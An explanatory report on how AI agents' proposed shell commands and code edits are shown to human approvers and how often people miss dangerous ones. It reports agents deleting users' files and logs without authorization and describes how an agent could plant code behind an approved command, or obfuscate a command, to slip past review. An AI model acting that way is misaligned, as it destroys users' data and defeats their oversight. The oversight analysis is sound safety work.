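# How AI agents' proposed actions are shown to the people who must approve them

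## What an approval request is and how to tell whether it works

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, define AI agents as systems that combine a language model with ordinary, non-AI components to call and run external tools. An agent can use these tools to search a mailbox, edit source code, send a message or delete a folder. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so many agents pause first and send an approval request, a message that asks a person to allow or refuse one proposed action. Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents in the early summer of 2026 and found that four used approval requests at least some of the time.

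Approval requests differ in what they show the person. Some show only the exact text that the computer will execute. Others add a sentence of explanation, fill in a small form with labelled fields, or state what the action will change. Working out which of these displays helps people refuse the right proposals involves both design and measurement, and both start from how the software stops an agent.

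### How the software holds an action back

A language model produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and the values the tool needs in a fixed format that other software can read. Writing the call does not itself change anything on the computer. *Handle approvals and user input*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build agents on its Claude models, lists what a call usually contains. A call to the shell, the program that runs typed commands, contains the command, a short description and a time limit. A call to edit a file contains the file's location, the old text and the new text.

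The surrounding software then checks the call against rules that the user or developer set earlier. If a rule forbids or allows the call, the software applies it without notifying anyone. If no rule decides, the software passes the call to a function the developer has written, and the agent's run stops until that function returns an answer. Anthropic sets no limit on the wait. If the person allows the call, the tool runs with either the model's values or values the person has changed. If the person refuses, the tool does not run, and the model receives the reason and may try another way.

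The developer decides how the approval request looks. The guide's own minimal example prints the tool's name, the command and, if there is one, the description, then asks for a "y" or an "n". Any reply other than "y" counts as a refusal. The same model writes both the command and the description. The shell executes only the command, and the example program prints the command and description without comparing them.

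### A request to delete files

Suppose a user is about to build a program, has little disk space left, and asks an agent to free some. The agent proposes this line:

`rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*`

The command `rm` deletes files, and the letters after it extend the deletion to folders and their contents and switch off the usual requests for confirmation. `$BUILD_DIR` is a variable, a name that the shell replaces with a stored value before it runs the line, and `/*` stands for everything inside that folder. If the variable holds the location of the project's build folder, the line empties that folder. If nobody has set the variable, the shell replaces it with nothing, leaving only `/*`. The line then targets everything under the root directory, the top of the file system.

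People have also made this mistake without AI. bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug* describes a script in the Linux version of Steam, a video-game store, that contained almost the same line with a variable called `STEAMROOT`. When Steam's data folder was missing, the variable was empty. File permissions kept ordinary users from deleting the operating system, but the line could still delete every file the user owned on any connected drive. Hackaday's *How A Steam Bug Once Deleted All Of Someone’s User Data* (2024) traces the loss to that empty variable and a second, unset variable, which triggered the reset routine containing the deletion. ShellCheck, a program that looks for errors in shell scripts, warns about this pattern. Its *SC2115* page recommends writing `${STEAMROOT:?}`, which makes the command fail if the variable is empty.

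Agents have since caused accidents too. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* (August 2026) describes a developer who wanted a script to clean up the temporary files that agents leave behind. During a test of the script's safety, he lost 700 GB of data and a week's work because of a mix-up of variables. A month earlier, *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor* (Jucan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed its GPT-5.6 model had deleted users' files without authorization. OpenAI called these rare deletions a mistake made in good faith.

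### What the person has to find out

The person who answers the request about the build folder needs to know what will run, what it will change, and whether that change is within what they asked for.

An approver who reads shell commands can see what will run but not what it will change, because that depends on the value of a variable and the command shows only the variable's name. The same command can empty one folder or, if the value is different, try to delete everything on the disk. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* addresses this gap for an automatic checker that can stand in for the human approver in the company's coding agent. The checker is instructed to judge an action by its real-world impact, not by the surface text of the command.

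The same article distinguishes actions that the user authorized from actions that merely relate to the user's goal. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The disk-space example has the same problem even when the variable is set correctly. The user asked for space and never mentioned the build folder, which might hold the only copy of last month's release. An approver who understood the command perfectly would still have to consider whether the user had authorized deleting that folder.

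Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, similarly argue that a reviewer must know what was allowed, what exactly is about to happen, and how earlier steps connect the two. In their view, conventional prompts show only part of what is about to happen and neither of the other two.

### One request in several forms

Here is the same proposal as a person might meet it on differently designed screens, in the case where the variable is unset.

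| Form | What the person reads |
|---|---|
| Raw command | `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*` |
| Structured preview | Action: delete. Target: `$BUILD_DIR/*`. Include subfolders: yes. Ask before each file: no. |
| Explanation | Deletes old build files, because the new build needs the space. |
| Consequence statement | `BUILD_DIR` is empty, so this will delete every file your account can delete, including your home folder. |

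The raw command is the exact text that will be executed. A structured preview is produced by ordinary software, without a language model, which sorts the action's actual arguments into labelled fields. The preview above copies the variable's name; a more thorough one would look up its value and show the target as `/*`. The explanation consists of a description, which states what the action does, followed by a rationale, which states why the agent should do it. Here the rationale is true but the description is false. If the variable were set, both would be true with the same wording.

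A display's fidelity is how closely what it shows matches what the computer will do. The consequence statement has the highest fidelity in the table, but it is also the only line that required someone to investigate the computer. A guessed consequence statement would be no better than the explanation.

The table doesn't include a code diff because the diff might be blank. A diff shows the lines that a change removes from and adds to files, usually those of a software project, and the proposed command edits no lines. Projects commonly leave build folders out of the version history that diffs rely on, and the user's photographs were never in it. The diff could therefore be blank whether the command is harmless or about to delete a home folder. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out more generally that a command can delete data and leave no trace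 in the resulting code.

Developers who carefully review agents' code do not seem to bring the same care to approving agents' actions. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure for the remaining developers was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The developers were describing their own habits and may have overstated their care, but the results are a reason not to treat evidence about code review as evidence about approval requests.

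### Approval rates and comprehension

Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of approval requests. That rate alone isn't enough to judge whether the requests work. It might reflect excellent judgment if nearly all the proposals were harmless, but it would be alarming if many were dangerous. An evaluation needs proposals that researchers already know to be harmless or dangerous, and it needs to count the approvals for each group separately.

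The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful or unauthorized proposals that people approve, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of harmless, authorized ones they approve. Hossain and colleagues, who compared four approval screens in an experiment, report both rates because a screen can lower the unsafe approval rate by making people reject everything. A warning in red capitals above every request might have that effect, and users would then lose much of what they wanted from an agent.

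Comprehension is a separate measure. It is the share of questions about the proposed action, such as which folder the command will empty, that people answer correctly. Comprehension does not always predict the decision. A cautious person may refuse the deletion without knowing what `-rf` means, and an expert in a hurry may approve a command that they could have explained in full.

### Separating judgment from a habit of saying yes

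When a new screen changes both approval rates, the results can be hard to interpret. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, is one way to combine the two rates. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who must catch inaccurate or unfair outputs from AI.

The theory pictures the person's suspicion as a quantity that varies from one proposal to the next. Safe proposals produce a bell curve of suspicion, unsafe proposals produce another one further up the scale, and the curves overlap. The person refuses whenever suspicion passes some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets it out for the simplest version of the model, in which both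 curves have the same width. At d′ = 0 the person cannot tell unsafe from safe at all. For approval requests the formula is:

d′ = z(share of unsafe proposals refused) − z(share of safe proposals refused)

The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A share of 50% gives 0, a share of 10% gives −1.28, and a share of 90% gives 1.28. The criterion c, which locates the threshold, is minus one half of the sum of the same two z values, so here a higher c means a stronger leaning towards approval.

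In an invented example, people using one screen approve 90 of 100 safe proposals and 50 of 100 unsafe ones. They refuse 50% of the unsafe proposals and 10% of the safe ones, so d′ is 0 − (−1.28), or 1.28. With a redesigned screen that includes a friendly explanation, people approve 95 safe proposals and 65 unsafe ones. They refuse 35% of the unsafe proposals and 5% of the safe ones, so d′ is −0.385 − (−1.645), or 1.26. The third row below adds an alarming screen that makes people wary of everything.

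| Screen | Safe proposals approved | Unsafe proposals approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Friendly explanation | 95 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 1.26 | 1.02 |
| Alarming warning | 70 of 100 | 23 of 100 | 1.26 | −0.11 |

Neither screen improved reviewers' ability to tell safe proposals from unsafe ones. The friendly screen lowered their threshold for approval, so a designer who looked only at the safe proposals would call it a success. The alarming screen cut unsafe approvals by more than half, but only by raising the threshold. A real improvement would look more like 90 safe and 30 unsafe approvals, for a d′ of 1.81.

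With 100 independent decisions of each sort, the standard error of each d′ in the table is about 0.2, so a small experiment can easily miss a modest improvement. The formula also gives no finite value if people refuse every unsafe proposal, because z(100%) is infinite. Researchers then adjust the counts slightly, as the perception study *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* does for false-alarm rates of zero.

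Experiments with people have found a shift in threshold without a gain in sensitivity. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, a task very different from approving commands. Some worked alone and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Those who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence before saying the theme was present, and the shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their knowledge had no effect on where they set the threshold.

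A general tendency to approve can be useful. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people deciding whether to take an AI's advice, and finds that a general tendency to accept it improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person. Much the same is true of approval requests when unsafe proposals are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 proposals are unsafe. With the original screen in the invented case, people would refuse 990 safe actions and approve 50 unsafe ones. With the friendly screen, they would refuse 495 safe actions and approve 65 unsafe ones, which is 33 fewer needless refusals for each additional unsafe action approved. That may be a fair exchange if the unsafe actions only misfile drafts, but a terrible one if they are deletions like the one in the example.

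## Raw shell commands

The simplest approval prompt shows the command and waits for a yes or no. The person sees exactly the text the shell will receive, but the shell rewrites that text before running it, and much of what the command does depends on things that are not in the text.

### From a line of text to an action

The Open Group (2024) publishes the standard that sets out the order in which Unix shells work. The shell splits the line into words and operators, replaces variables and other placeholders, opens any files that the line redirects to or from, and only then starts a program. Suppose that in the disk-space example, `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*`, the variable holds `/home/ana/app/build`. The shell then does the following:

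1. It splits the line into three words: `rm`, `-rf` and `"$BUILD_DIR"/*`.
2. It replaces the variable's name with its value, which gives `"/home/ana/app/build"/*`.
3. It looks inside that folder and replaces the pattern with the names it finds there, perhaps `/home/ana/app/build/main.js` and `/home/ana/app/build/old`.
4. It removes the quotation marks and starts `rm` with the list of names.

The program `rm` therefore never receives the variable or the asterisk, which defeats one safeguard. GNU `rm`, the usual version on Linux, will not delete the root directory `/` and its contents by default. But if the variable is empty, the third step turns `/*` into `/bin`, `/boot`, `/dev` and so on, none of which is `/`. In the comments on GamingOnLinux's *steam has a rather silly bug and it can remove your files* (2015), one reader proposed this safeguard as a remedy for the Steam bug, and another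 explained why it would not help.

Small changes in punctuation can change what a command deletes. In `"$BUILD_DIR/*"` the asterisk is inside the quotation marks, so the shell treats it as an ordinary character and the command looks for a file named `*`. Without quotation marks, the shell splits the variable's value at each space. If `BUILD_DIR` were `/home/ana/my app/build`, then `rm -rf $BUILD_DIR/*` would delete `/home/ana/my`, if it existed, and the contents of any `app/build` folder in the shell's current directory.

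The shell matches a wildcard such as `*` to filenames when the command runs, which may be some time after the person read it. The command will therefore also affect any matching file that another program saves into the folder while the request is waiting. GNU's *Filename Expansion* explains that in Bash, a widely used shell, a pattern that matches nothing may stay as it is, disappear from the line or stop the command from running, depending on which options are on.

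Command substitution puts the output of one command inside another. For example, an agent might propose `rm -rf "$(./find-build-dir)"/*`. The shell first runs `find-build-dir`, then inserts whatever it prints. If it prints nothing, the target becomes `/*`. ShellCheck warns that this can happen even when the inner command looks obviously correct, because a system that has reached its limits may fail to start it. The request can't show the approver the inner command's output, because that output doesn't exist until the command runs.

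A pipe, written `|`, sends the output of one program to the next. The line `cat old-builds.txt | xargs rm -rf` deletes whatever the text file lists, so the targets are in the file and not in the request. Pipes can also make a command unreadable. scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* gives this example of a line that would slip past a list of forbidden commands:

`echo "ZWNobyAiY291bGQgaGF2ZSBiZWVuIHJtIC1yZiAvICI=" | base64 -d | bash`

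In one example, the first part of a command prints encoded text, the second decodes it, and the third runs the result as a shell command. The decoded command only prints "could have been rm -rf /". All of the code is on the screen, but few people could tell what it does without decoding it.

Redirection with `>` sends output to a file. An agent checking what is taking up space might propose `du -sh "$BUILD_DIR"/* > report.txt`, which measures each item in the folder and saves the sizes. If `report.txt` already exists, the shell empties it before starting `du`, so the old report is lost even if the measurement fails, unless the user has switched on an option that prevents overwriting. Using `>>` instead would add the sizes to the end of the file.

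Chaining puts several commands on one line. `cd "$BUILD_DIR" && rm -rf *` moves into the build folder and, only if that succeeds, deletes what is there. `cd "$BUILD_DIR"; rm -rf *` runs the deletion either way, so if the build folder no longer exists, it deletes the contents of whatever folder the shell was already in.

Even the word `rm` has no fixed meaning. A user can define an alias or function with that name. If neither exists, the shell searches a list of folders and runs the first program called `rm` that it finds.

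A raw command shows exactly what the shell will execute, but often not what the effects will be. A carefully written command can rule out some of them. With the `:?` that ShellCheck recommends, as in `rm -rf "${BUILD_DIR:?}"/*`, the deletion can't run if the variable is unset or empty. Without the colon, the shell stops only if the variable is unset, and an empty value still leads to `/*`. An approver who knows the notation can tell from the `:?` that an empty variable won't make the command delete everything under `/`, but can't tell which folder the command will empty.

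### Commands that run code from elsewhere

Variables and wildcards leave out some details of what a command will do. Indirection can leave out all of them, because the command runs other code that does not appear in its text.

A shell command may not show the approver what it will do. For example, `npm run analyze` uses npm, a program that manages JavaScript projects. According to npm's documentation, `npm run` runs an arbitrary command from the "scripts" list in the project's `package.json` file. The command labeled "analyze" might measure the size of the program or send the user's passwords to a stranger. In the disk-space example, the agent could propose `npm run clean`, and the approver would have to open `package.json` to see the deletion command and any mistake in it.

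An approver could open the file, but that may not be enough. In a discussion of *Continue?* (Wirbelwind, 2026), which presented a game about approval requests, on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a commenter called dns_snek described how an agent could exploit `npm run build`. If the agent can edit project files without asking, it can change the command in `package.json`. It can also leave `package.json` unchanged and plant code in a file that the command loads, or in a third-party package that this file loads. The approval request would look the same in every case.

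Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, imagines a harder case, in which a malicious package comes with instructions to fetch some model files before testing. The command for fetching them downloads and runs a second package, which steals the user's data. When the approval request appears, the harmful code may not be on the user's computer yet, leaving no local file to inspect.

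Standing permissions have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of its coding agent had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without an approval request. Many of these rules covered any command that starts with `python` or `node`, two programs that run whatever code they receive. Anthropic considers such a rule practically the same as allowing every shell command. Its automated reviewer ignores these rules, as well as rules that allow package managers' "run" commands.

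### A game with 409,000 decisions

Wirbelwind's game gives the player 60 seconds to approve or deny commands from an imaginary coding agent. A log of the agent's recent steps appears above each request. Players' comments show that the agent also described its commands in words, so the game did not test raw text alone. The player loses points for approving a threat or blocking a safe command, and the game freezes for a couple of seconds after each mistake.

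scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, published in August 2026, reports results from more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. Mean accuracy was 66.3%, which the author treats as the share of threats that the average player caught. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Another 7% approved everything. The article doesn't give an overall refusal rate for safe commands, so d′ can't be calculated.

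How often players approved a threat depended heavily on its type:

| Type of threat | Example | Share approved |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Deleting everything on the disk | 11.7% |
| Persistent change | Adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running untrusted code | Installing a package with a deceptively similar name | 33.4% |
| Scope violation | `cat ~/.aws/credentials` | 35.0% |

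Players did best when the damage was clear from the command itself. In the last row, `cat` only displays a file, but that file contains the keys to a cloud account, and the agent had no legitimate reason to read it. A player who knew exactly what `cat` does could still miss both problems.

Of the 37 threats, players missed `npm run analyze` most often, approving it 64.7% of the time. They approved `npm run setup` 48.0% of the time and `npm run deploy` 44.9%. Overall, they approved these three 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the other threats that sent data out or ran untrusted code. The attacks themselves also differed, so the wording of the commands may not explain the whole gap.

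Most players approved `npm run analyze` even though the game had printed the script in the log just above the request, including the part that sent the analyzer's output to an outside server. The author suspects that they did not read the log closely, which is plausible because they were being timed. If so, printing the hidden script somewhere on the screen doesn't solve the problem of indirection, at least for people in a hurry.

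Players also refused many commands that the game counted as harmless. They blocked `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time. This command, the game's closest item to the disk-space example, deletes a folder of build output. One player in Wirbelwind's thread said he had declined commands like this because the game never showed which folder the agent was working in. Players blocked `kill $(lsof -t -i:3000)` 43% of the time. It stops every process using port 3000, and another commenter pointed out that those could include the user's browser. The harmless command they blocked most often, at 59%, told npm to download packages from a company's internal server.

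Some of these refusals look like good judgment, which makes the game's answer key questionable. After a player objected to the internal-server command in May, Wirbelwind agreed to move it to the threats that make a persistent change, but the August results still list it as harmless. Players also argued over `cat ~/.zshrc`, which displays a user's shell settings; 45.9% approved it. The game counted it as a threat because many developers store passwords in that file, but others publish theirs. Whether the command is safe depends on what the user keeps in the file, which the command's text doesn't show.

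The author calls it a game, not an academic study. Players volunteered, and some may have played repeatedly and learned the answers. A few submitted scores without playing. About 34% of the commands were threats, far more than in ordinary work, so players had reason to be suspicious. That probably made them catch more threats than they would have at work, while the 60-second limit probably made them catch fewer. The overall figure of 66.3% is therefore weak evidence of how people perform in real use. The differences between types of threat are more useful, because all types appeared under the same conditions.

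### Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic earlier reported that users approved 93% of requests in real use. In August 2026 it reported 97%, without explaining the difference, and acknowledged that most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands. It contrasts the 3% of requests that users refuse with the 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks that they reject. But people might reject a plan because they want the work done another way, so this doesn't show that they are better at spotting danger in plans.

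The same article describes an experiment that comes closer to measuring the unsafe approval rate. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment, where once in each session a "clearly dangerous" command replaced the one in an approval request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, so the unsafe approval rate was 86.4%.

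Anthropic says little about what was on the screen. It states that "only the text of the prompt testers saw was changed", and that approving the request never ran anything dangerous. It does not reproduce a request, list the dangerous commands or mention whether a description from the agent appeared beside them. A description left over from the original, harmless command would have contradicted the dangerous one, and a careful reader might have noticed. A new description that made the dangerous command sound routine would have made the danger harder to notice. If there was no description, the testers had only the raw command to judge. Until Anthropic publishes the screens, the 13.6% figure can't be attributed to any particular form of display.

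Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests. Habituation probably explains a large part of the drop. But Anthropic doesn't say that it chose the moment of the swap at random, and testers who reached 50 requests may also have been clicking fastest all along.

The testers' approval rate for legitimate requests is also missing, so their sensitivity is unknown. If they refused 3% of harmless requests, the rate at which ordinary users refuse requests of all kinds, d′ would be about 0.8 and the criterion about 1.5. That would mean they had some ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones, and a very strong bias towards approving.

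The testers also had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs and the project wasn't real. Some may reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. A developer whose own home folder was at stake might have been more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which ought to have made them more careful than usual. Even if working developers refuse two or three times as often, the 13.6% refusal rate is hard to explain away entirely.

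Anthropic used the result to support its product. In the article, it announces that the automated reviewer will become the default on most plans, and reports that the reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers refused 6 that it had allowed, which leaves 110 that both allowed. Willison, an independent software developer, accepts that people who must confirm every few steps will not behave safely, but he points to the 11% that the reviewer missed. He also asks for independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks hidden in web pages and files. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to production systems.

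### The case for showing the exact text

The best reason to show the raw command is that it is accurate even when the agent's description of it is wrong. If an agent writes "deletes old build files" about a command that would delete a home folder, the approver can still see the actual command. For a similar reason, Anthropic's automated reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's prose, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision.

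The argument about fidelity holds, but both sets of results suggest that a lack of fidelity was not the main obstacle. The game's players approved `cat ~/.aws/credentials` although nothing in the command was false. They also approved `npm run analyze` with the harmful script printed above it. Anthropic's testers approved commands that the company considered clearly dangerous. In each case, people were shown the exact text but either did not read it or did not know what it implied. Someone who cannot read shell commands gets even less from the exact text and needs a plain-language translation, which might be wrong.

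These results show that displaying the exact command is not enough to protect the user. They don't show that raw text is worse than other displays, because neither the game nor the experiment compared it with one, and they don't show how well people do with raw text alone. Players refused 88% of the obviously destructive commands even while being timed, so the text is useful when the harm is visible in it and the reader is looking for harm. That is a good reason to keep the command in the request. Another is that users need something exact to check any explanation against.

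For the build folder, a suspicious expert could type `echo "$BUILD_DIR"` to see what the variable holds, but the result would apply only to the terminal window they typed it in. The agent's shell is a separate process, where the variable may have a different value or none.

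## Code diffs

When an agent proposes to edit a file, the approval request can show a diff of the removed and added lines. Ordinary software computes the diff from the file's current text and the agent's new text, so a false description from the agent can't alter it. Developers have long used diffs to review each other's code, and experiments have measured how many errors reviewers catch. These experiments are the closest evidence about diffs in approval requests, although a code reviewer usually has more time than an approver and knows that the job is to find faults.

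### How software computes a diff

A diff program treats each version of a file as a list of lines and looks for the longest common subsequence. This is the longest list of lines that appear in both versions in the same order, even if other lines come between them. The program marks the remaining lines of the old version as removed, with a minus sign, and the remaining lines of the new version as added, with a plus sign.

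Suppose a script has three lines. `mkdir -p backup` creates a backup folder, `cp -r notes backup` copies a folder of notes into it, and `rm -rf notes` deletes the original. An agent swaps the last two lines, so the script now deletes the notes before it tries to copy them.

The program can compare the two versions by filling in a table whose entry L(i, j) is the length of the longest common subsequence of the first i old lines and the first j new lines. L(i, j) is 0 when i or j is 0. If old line i and new line j are identical, L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1. If they differ, L(i, j) is the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1).

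| | New 1: `mkdir` | New 2: `rm` | New 3: `cp` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1: `mkdir` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Old 2: `cp` | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Old 3: `rm` | 1 | 2 | 2 |

With m old lines and n new lines, the shortest possible diff marks m + n − 2L(m, n) lines, which here is 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. The program works back from the last cell to find which two. In this case there are two equally short answers, and one of them is:

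```
 mkdir -p backup
-cp -r notes backup
 rm -rf notes
+cp -r notes backup
```

The diff is accurate, but the line that now destroys the notes has no mark. Someone who reads only the marked lines sees a backup command disappear and come back. Git, the program most developers use to record versions of their code, can colour moved lines differently, but the default mode of that feature ignores moves as short as this one. (Git also uses a faster method than the full table, which Eugene Myers published in 1986.)

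Most review tools group edits by file and list the files alphabetically (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022, *First Come First Served*). They show some unchanged lines around each edit for context. Git's default is three lines on either side.

### One changed line in a build script

The program `make` runs named groups of commands from a file called a Makefile. Here is a small one:

```
OUT = build

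all:
	mkdir -p $(OUT)
	cp src/*.js $(OUT)

clean:
	rm -rf $(OUT)/*
```

Typing `make all` copies the program's files into the `build` folder, and typing `make clean` empties that folder. Suppose the web server expects the files in the project's top folder, and a developer asks an agent to put them there. The agent proposes this edit:

```
-OUT = build
+OUT = .
 
 all:
 	mkdir -p $(OUT)
```

The dot stands for the current folder, and the edit does what the developer asked. But `make clean`, which used to run `rm -rf build/*`, will now run `rm -rf ./*`. That deletes everything in the project's top folder except items whose names begin with a dot. Git keeps its history in one of those items, so the developer could recover anything already recorded there, but not the work done since.

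The deletion command is on the eighth line of the Makefile, too far from the edit to appear in the diff. A week later, the agent may ask to run `make clean`, which the developer has approved many times. This indirection is spread over two approval requests, which show the exact edit and the exact command the agent runs, but not the deletion command in the Makefile.

### What else the marked lines leave out

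Rejecting an edit in a diff can't prevent damage that an agent does outside a project's files. *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) reports two such cases from a study of developers working with a coding agent on real problems. One developer was reading a test log when the agent, without being asked, ran new tests that deleted the log. Another had to abandon a problem after the agent ran a long series of commands that corrupted the environment the code ran in.

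Generated files can make a diff too long to review carefully. When an agent adds one package to a JavaScript project, npm may rewrite hundreds of lines in the lock file, which records the exact version and download address of every package. A malicious address would appear there in plain text, but few people read lock files line by line, and GitHub collapses many generated files by default.

The code a reviewer needs may also be far from the edit. Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova (2026), in *CG-Diff*, inspected 15 pull requests (sets of proposed changes to a project). Among the cases where one changed function called another, they judged that a reviewer would have to read the called function in 110. In 58 of those, the called function was in a different file. The reviewer could find all of these functions in the same pull request, but not by reading down the page.

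A diff doesn't include the user's instructions either, so it can't show whether the user asked for a change. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that tries to check this. One language model infers what the developer wanted from the conversation with the agent, another summarizes the diff without seeing that conversation, and a third scores how far the summary diverges from the inferred intent. On 118 diffs, the scores agreed closely with human annotators' scores. The system also picks out the few regions of a large diff that most deserve a person's attention. Maddila and colleagues consider line-by-line review unworkable at the rate agents now produce code, and 69% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey agreed that it could not keep up.

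### Diffs that follow the program's structure

Some diff programs compare syntax trees instead of lines. They parse each version into nested parts, such as functions, conditions and values, then match the parts. If an agent only changes the indentation of a block, a line diff may mark every line, while a tree diff can leave the block unmarked. Some tree diffs also recognize moved code. In the Makefile, a tree diff would only narrow the mark from the whole first line to the change from `build` to `.`, which would not help someone wondering about `make clean`.

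Gyawali and colleagues' tool arranges changes by which function calls which. It starts with each changed function that no other changed function calls, and beneath each one it places the functions that one calls, even if they are in different files. Seven developers reviewed one pull request with this tool and another with GitHub's ordinary view. The tool helped them orient themselves before they read the code closely, and they searched and scrolled less. Some found it disorienting that the same function could appear in several places. Changes outside any function, such as those to shared variables, were also harder to notice.

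`OUT` is a shared variable in the Makefile. The tool attaches a changed variable to the function that refers to it most often, so the edit would appear beside `all`, which uses `OUT` twice, rather than `clean`, which uses it once. The study examined how people navigate a change, so it doesn't establish whether this layout helps them catch more errors.

### How many errors reviewers catch

In two online experiments, researchers asked developers to review Java code in ordinary two-pane diffs, without telling them beforehand that they had planted flaws in the code.

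In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) gave 146 participants a change of about 140 lines to software that manages employees' holidays. For 80 of them, the code inserted user text directly into a database query, a well-known flaw called SQL injection that lets an attacker add their own commands. For the other 66, the code accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative one. The visible code was enough to detect either flaw.

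Fregnan and colleagues tested whether the order of files matters. They gave 106 participants a change to five short files, with one bug in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for about half of them. One bug was a customer discount condition that left out a membership level, and the other was a missing `break` statement that added an extra shipping charge.

| Planted flaw | Participants who found it |
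|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| Missing range check | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Discount bug, first file | 34 of 56 (61%) |
| Discount bug, last file | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break`, first file | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| Missing `break`, last file | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the `break` bug was not statistically significant. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Nearly three quarters of them said afterwards that position had not affected whether they found the bugs.

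Both teams excluded participants who had clearly not tried, so the rates may overstate how well reviewers perform in general. Every participant received faulty code, so the experiments have no equivalent of the legitimate approval rate, which is needed to calculate d′. Still, a lack of fidelity probably does not explain the range from 21% to 65%, because the diffs contained everything the reviewers needed.

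The effect of file order looks much weaker in ordinary projects. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, examined 330,343 pull requests and counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to touch it contained a bug fix for that file. The share of files with a missed bug rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth, but the correlation with position was only 0.02. The measure is crude because it identifies bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "error" and labels more than half of all files as buggy. The result for pull request size is more persuasive. Each additional file in a pull request cut the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%.

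If an agent asks about each edit separately, the approver avoids the long list of files but no longer sees each edit alongside the others. Neither arrangement would have shown the developer the last line of the Makefile.

### Reviewing what agents wrote

People seem to look at code differently when they believe an AI wrote it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. Parts of the files were labelled as generated by a language model, although people had written all of the code. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% where the code was complex, but their eye movements did not indicate a more thorough reading. The study did not count how many faults participants found.

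*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 447 Microsoft engineers rated the same code and its author. Whether the author had disclosed using AI made no detectable difference to the ratings. Almost all of the engineers used AI to write code themselves. The experiment measured ratings rather than bug detection, though some participants at first left no comments even on code with planted bugs, and the researchers had to make at least one comment compulsory.

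*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 GitHub pull requests from agents. That figure can mislead, because someone may have read the code without leaving a trace, and because some projects review very little. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' pull requests went without review, compared with 35% of the human-written ones. Among the pull requests that were reviewed, people alone reviewed 8% of the agents' and 25% of the human-written ones, while AI tools did some or all of the reviewing for the rest. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed test.

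AI reviewers can find some of the bugs that people overlook. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best AI reviewer caught 64.2% of bugs that people had found only after the change was merged. This suggests that many of the missed bugs could have been found during review, though the figure doesn't measure how many harmless changes the same reviewer would flag.

### Why careful reviewers approve actions without looking

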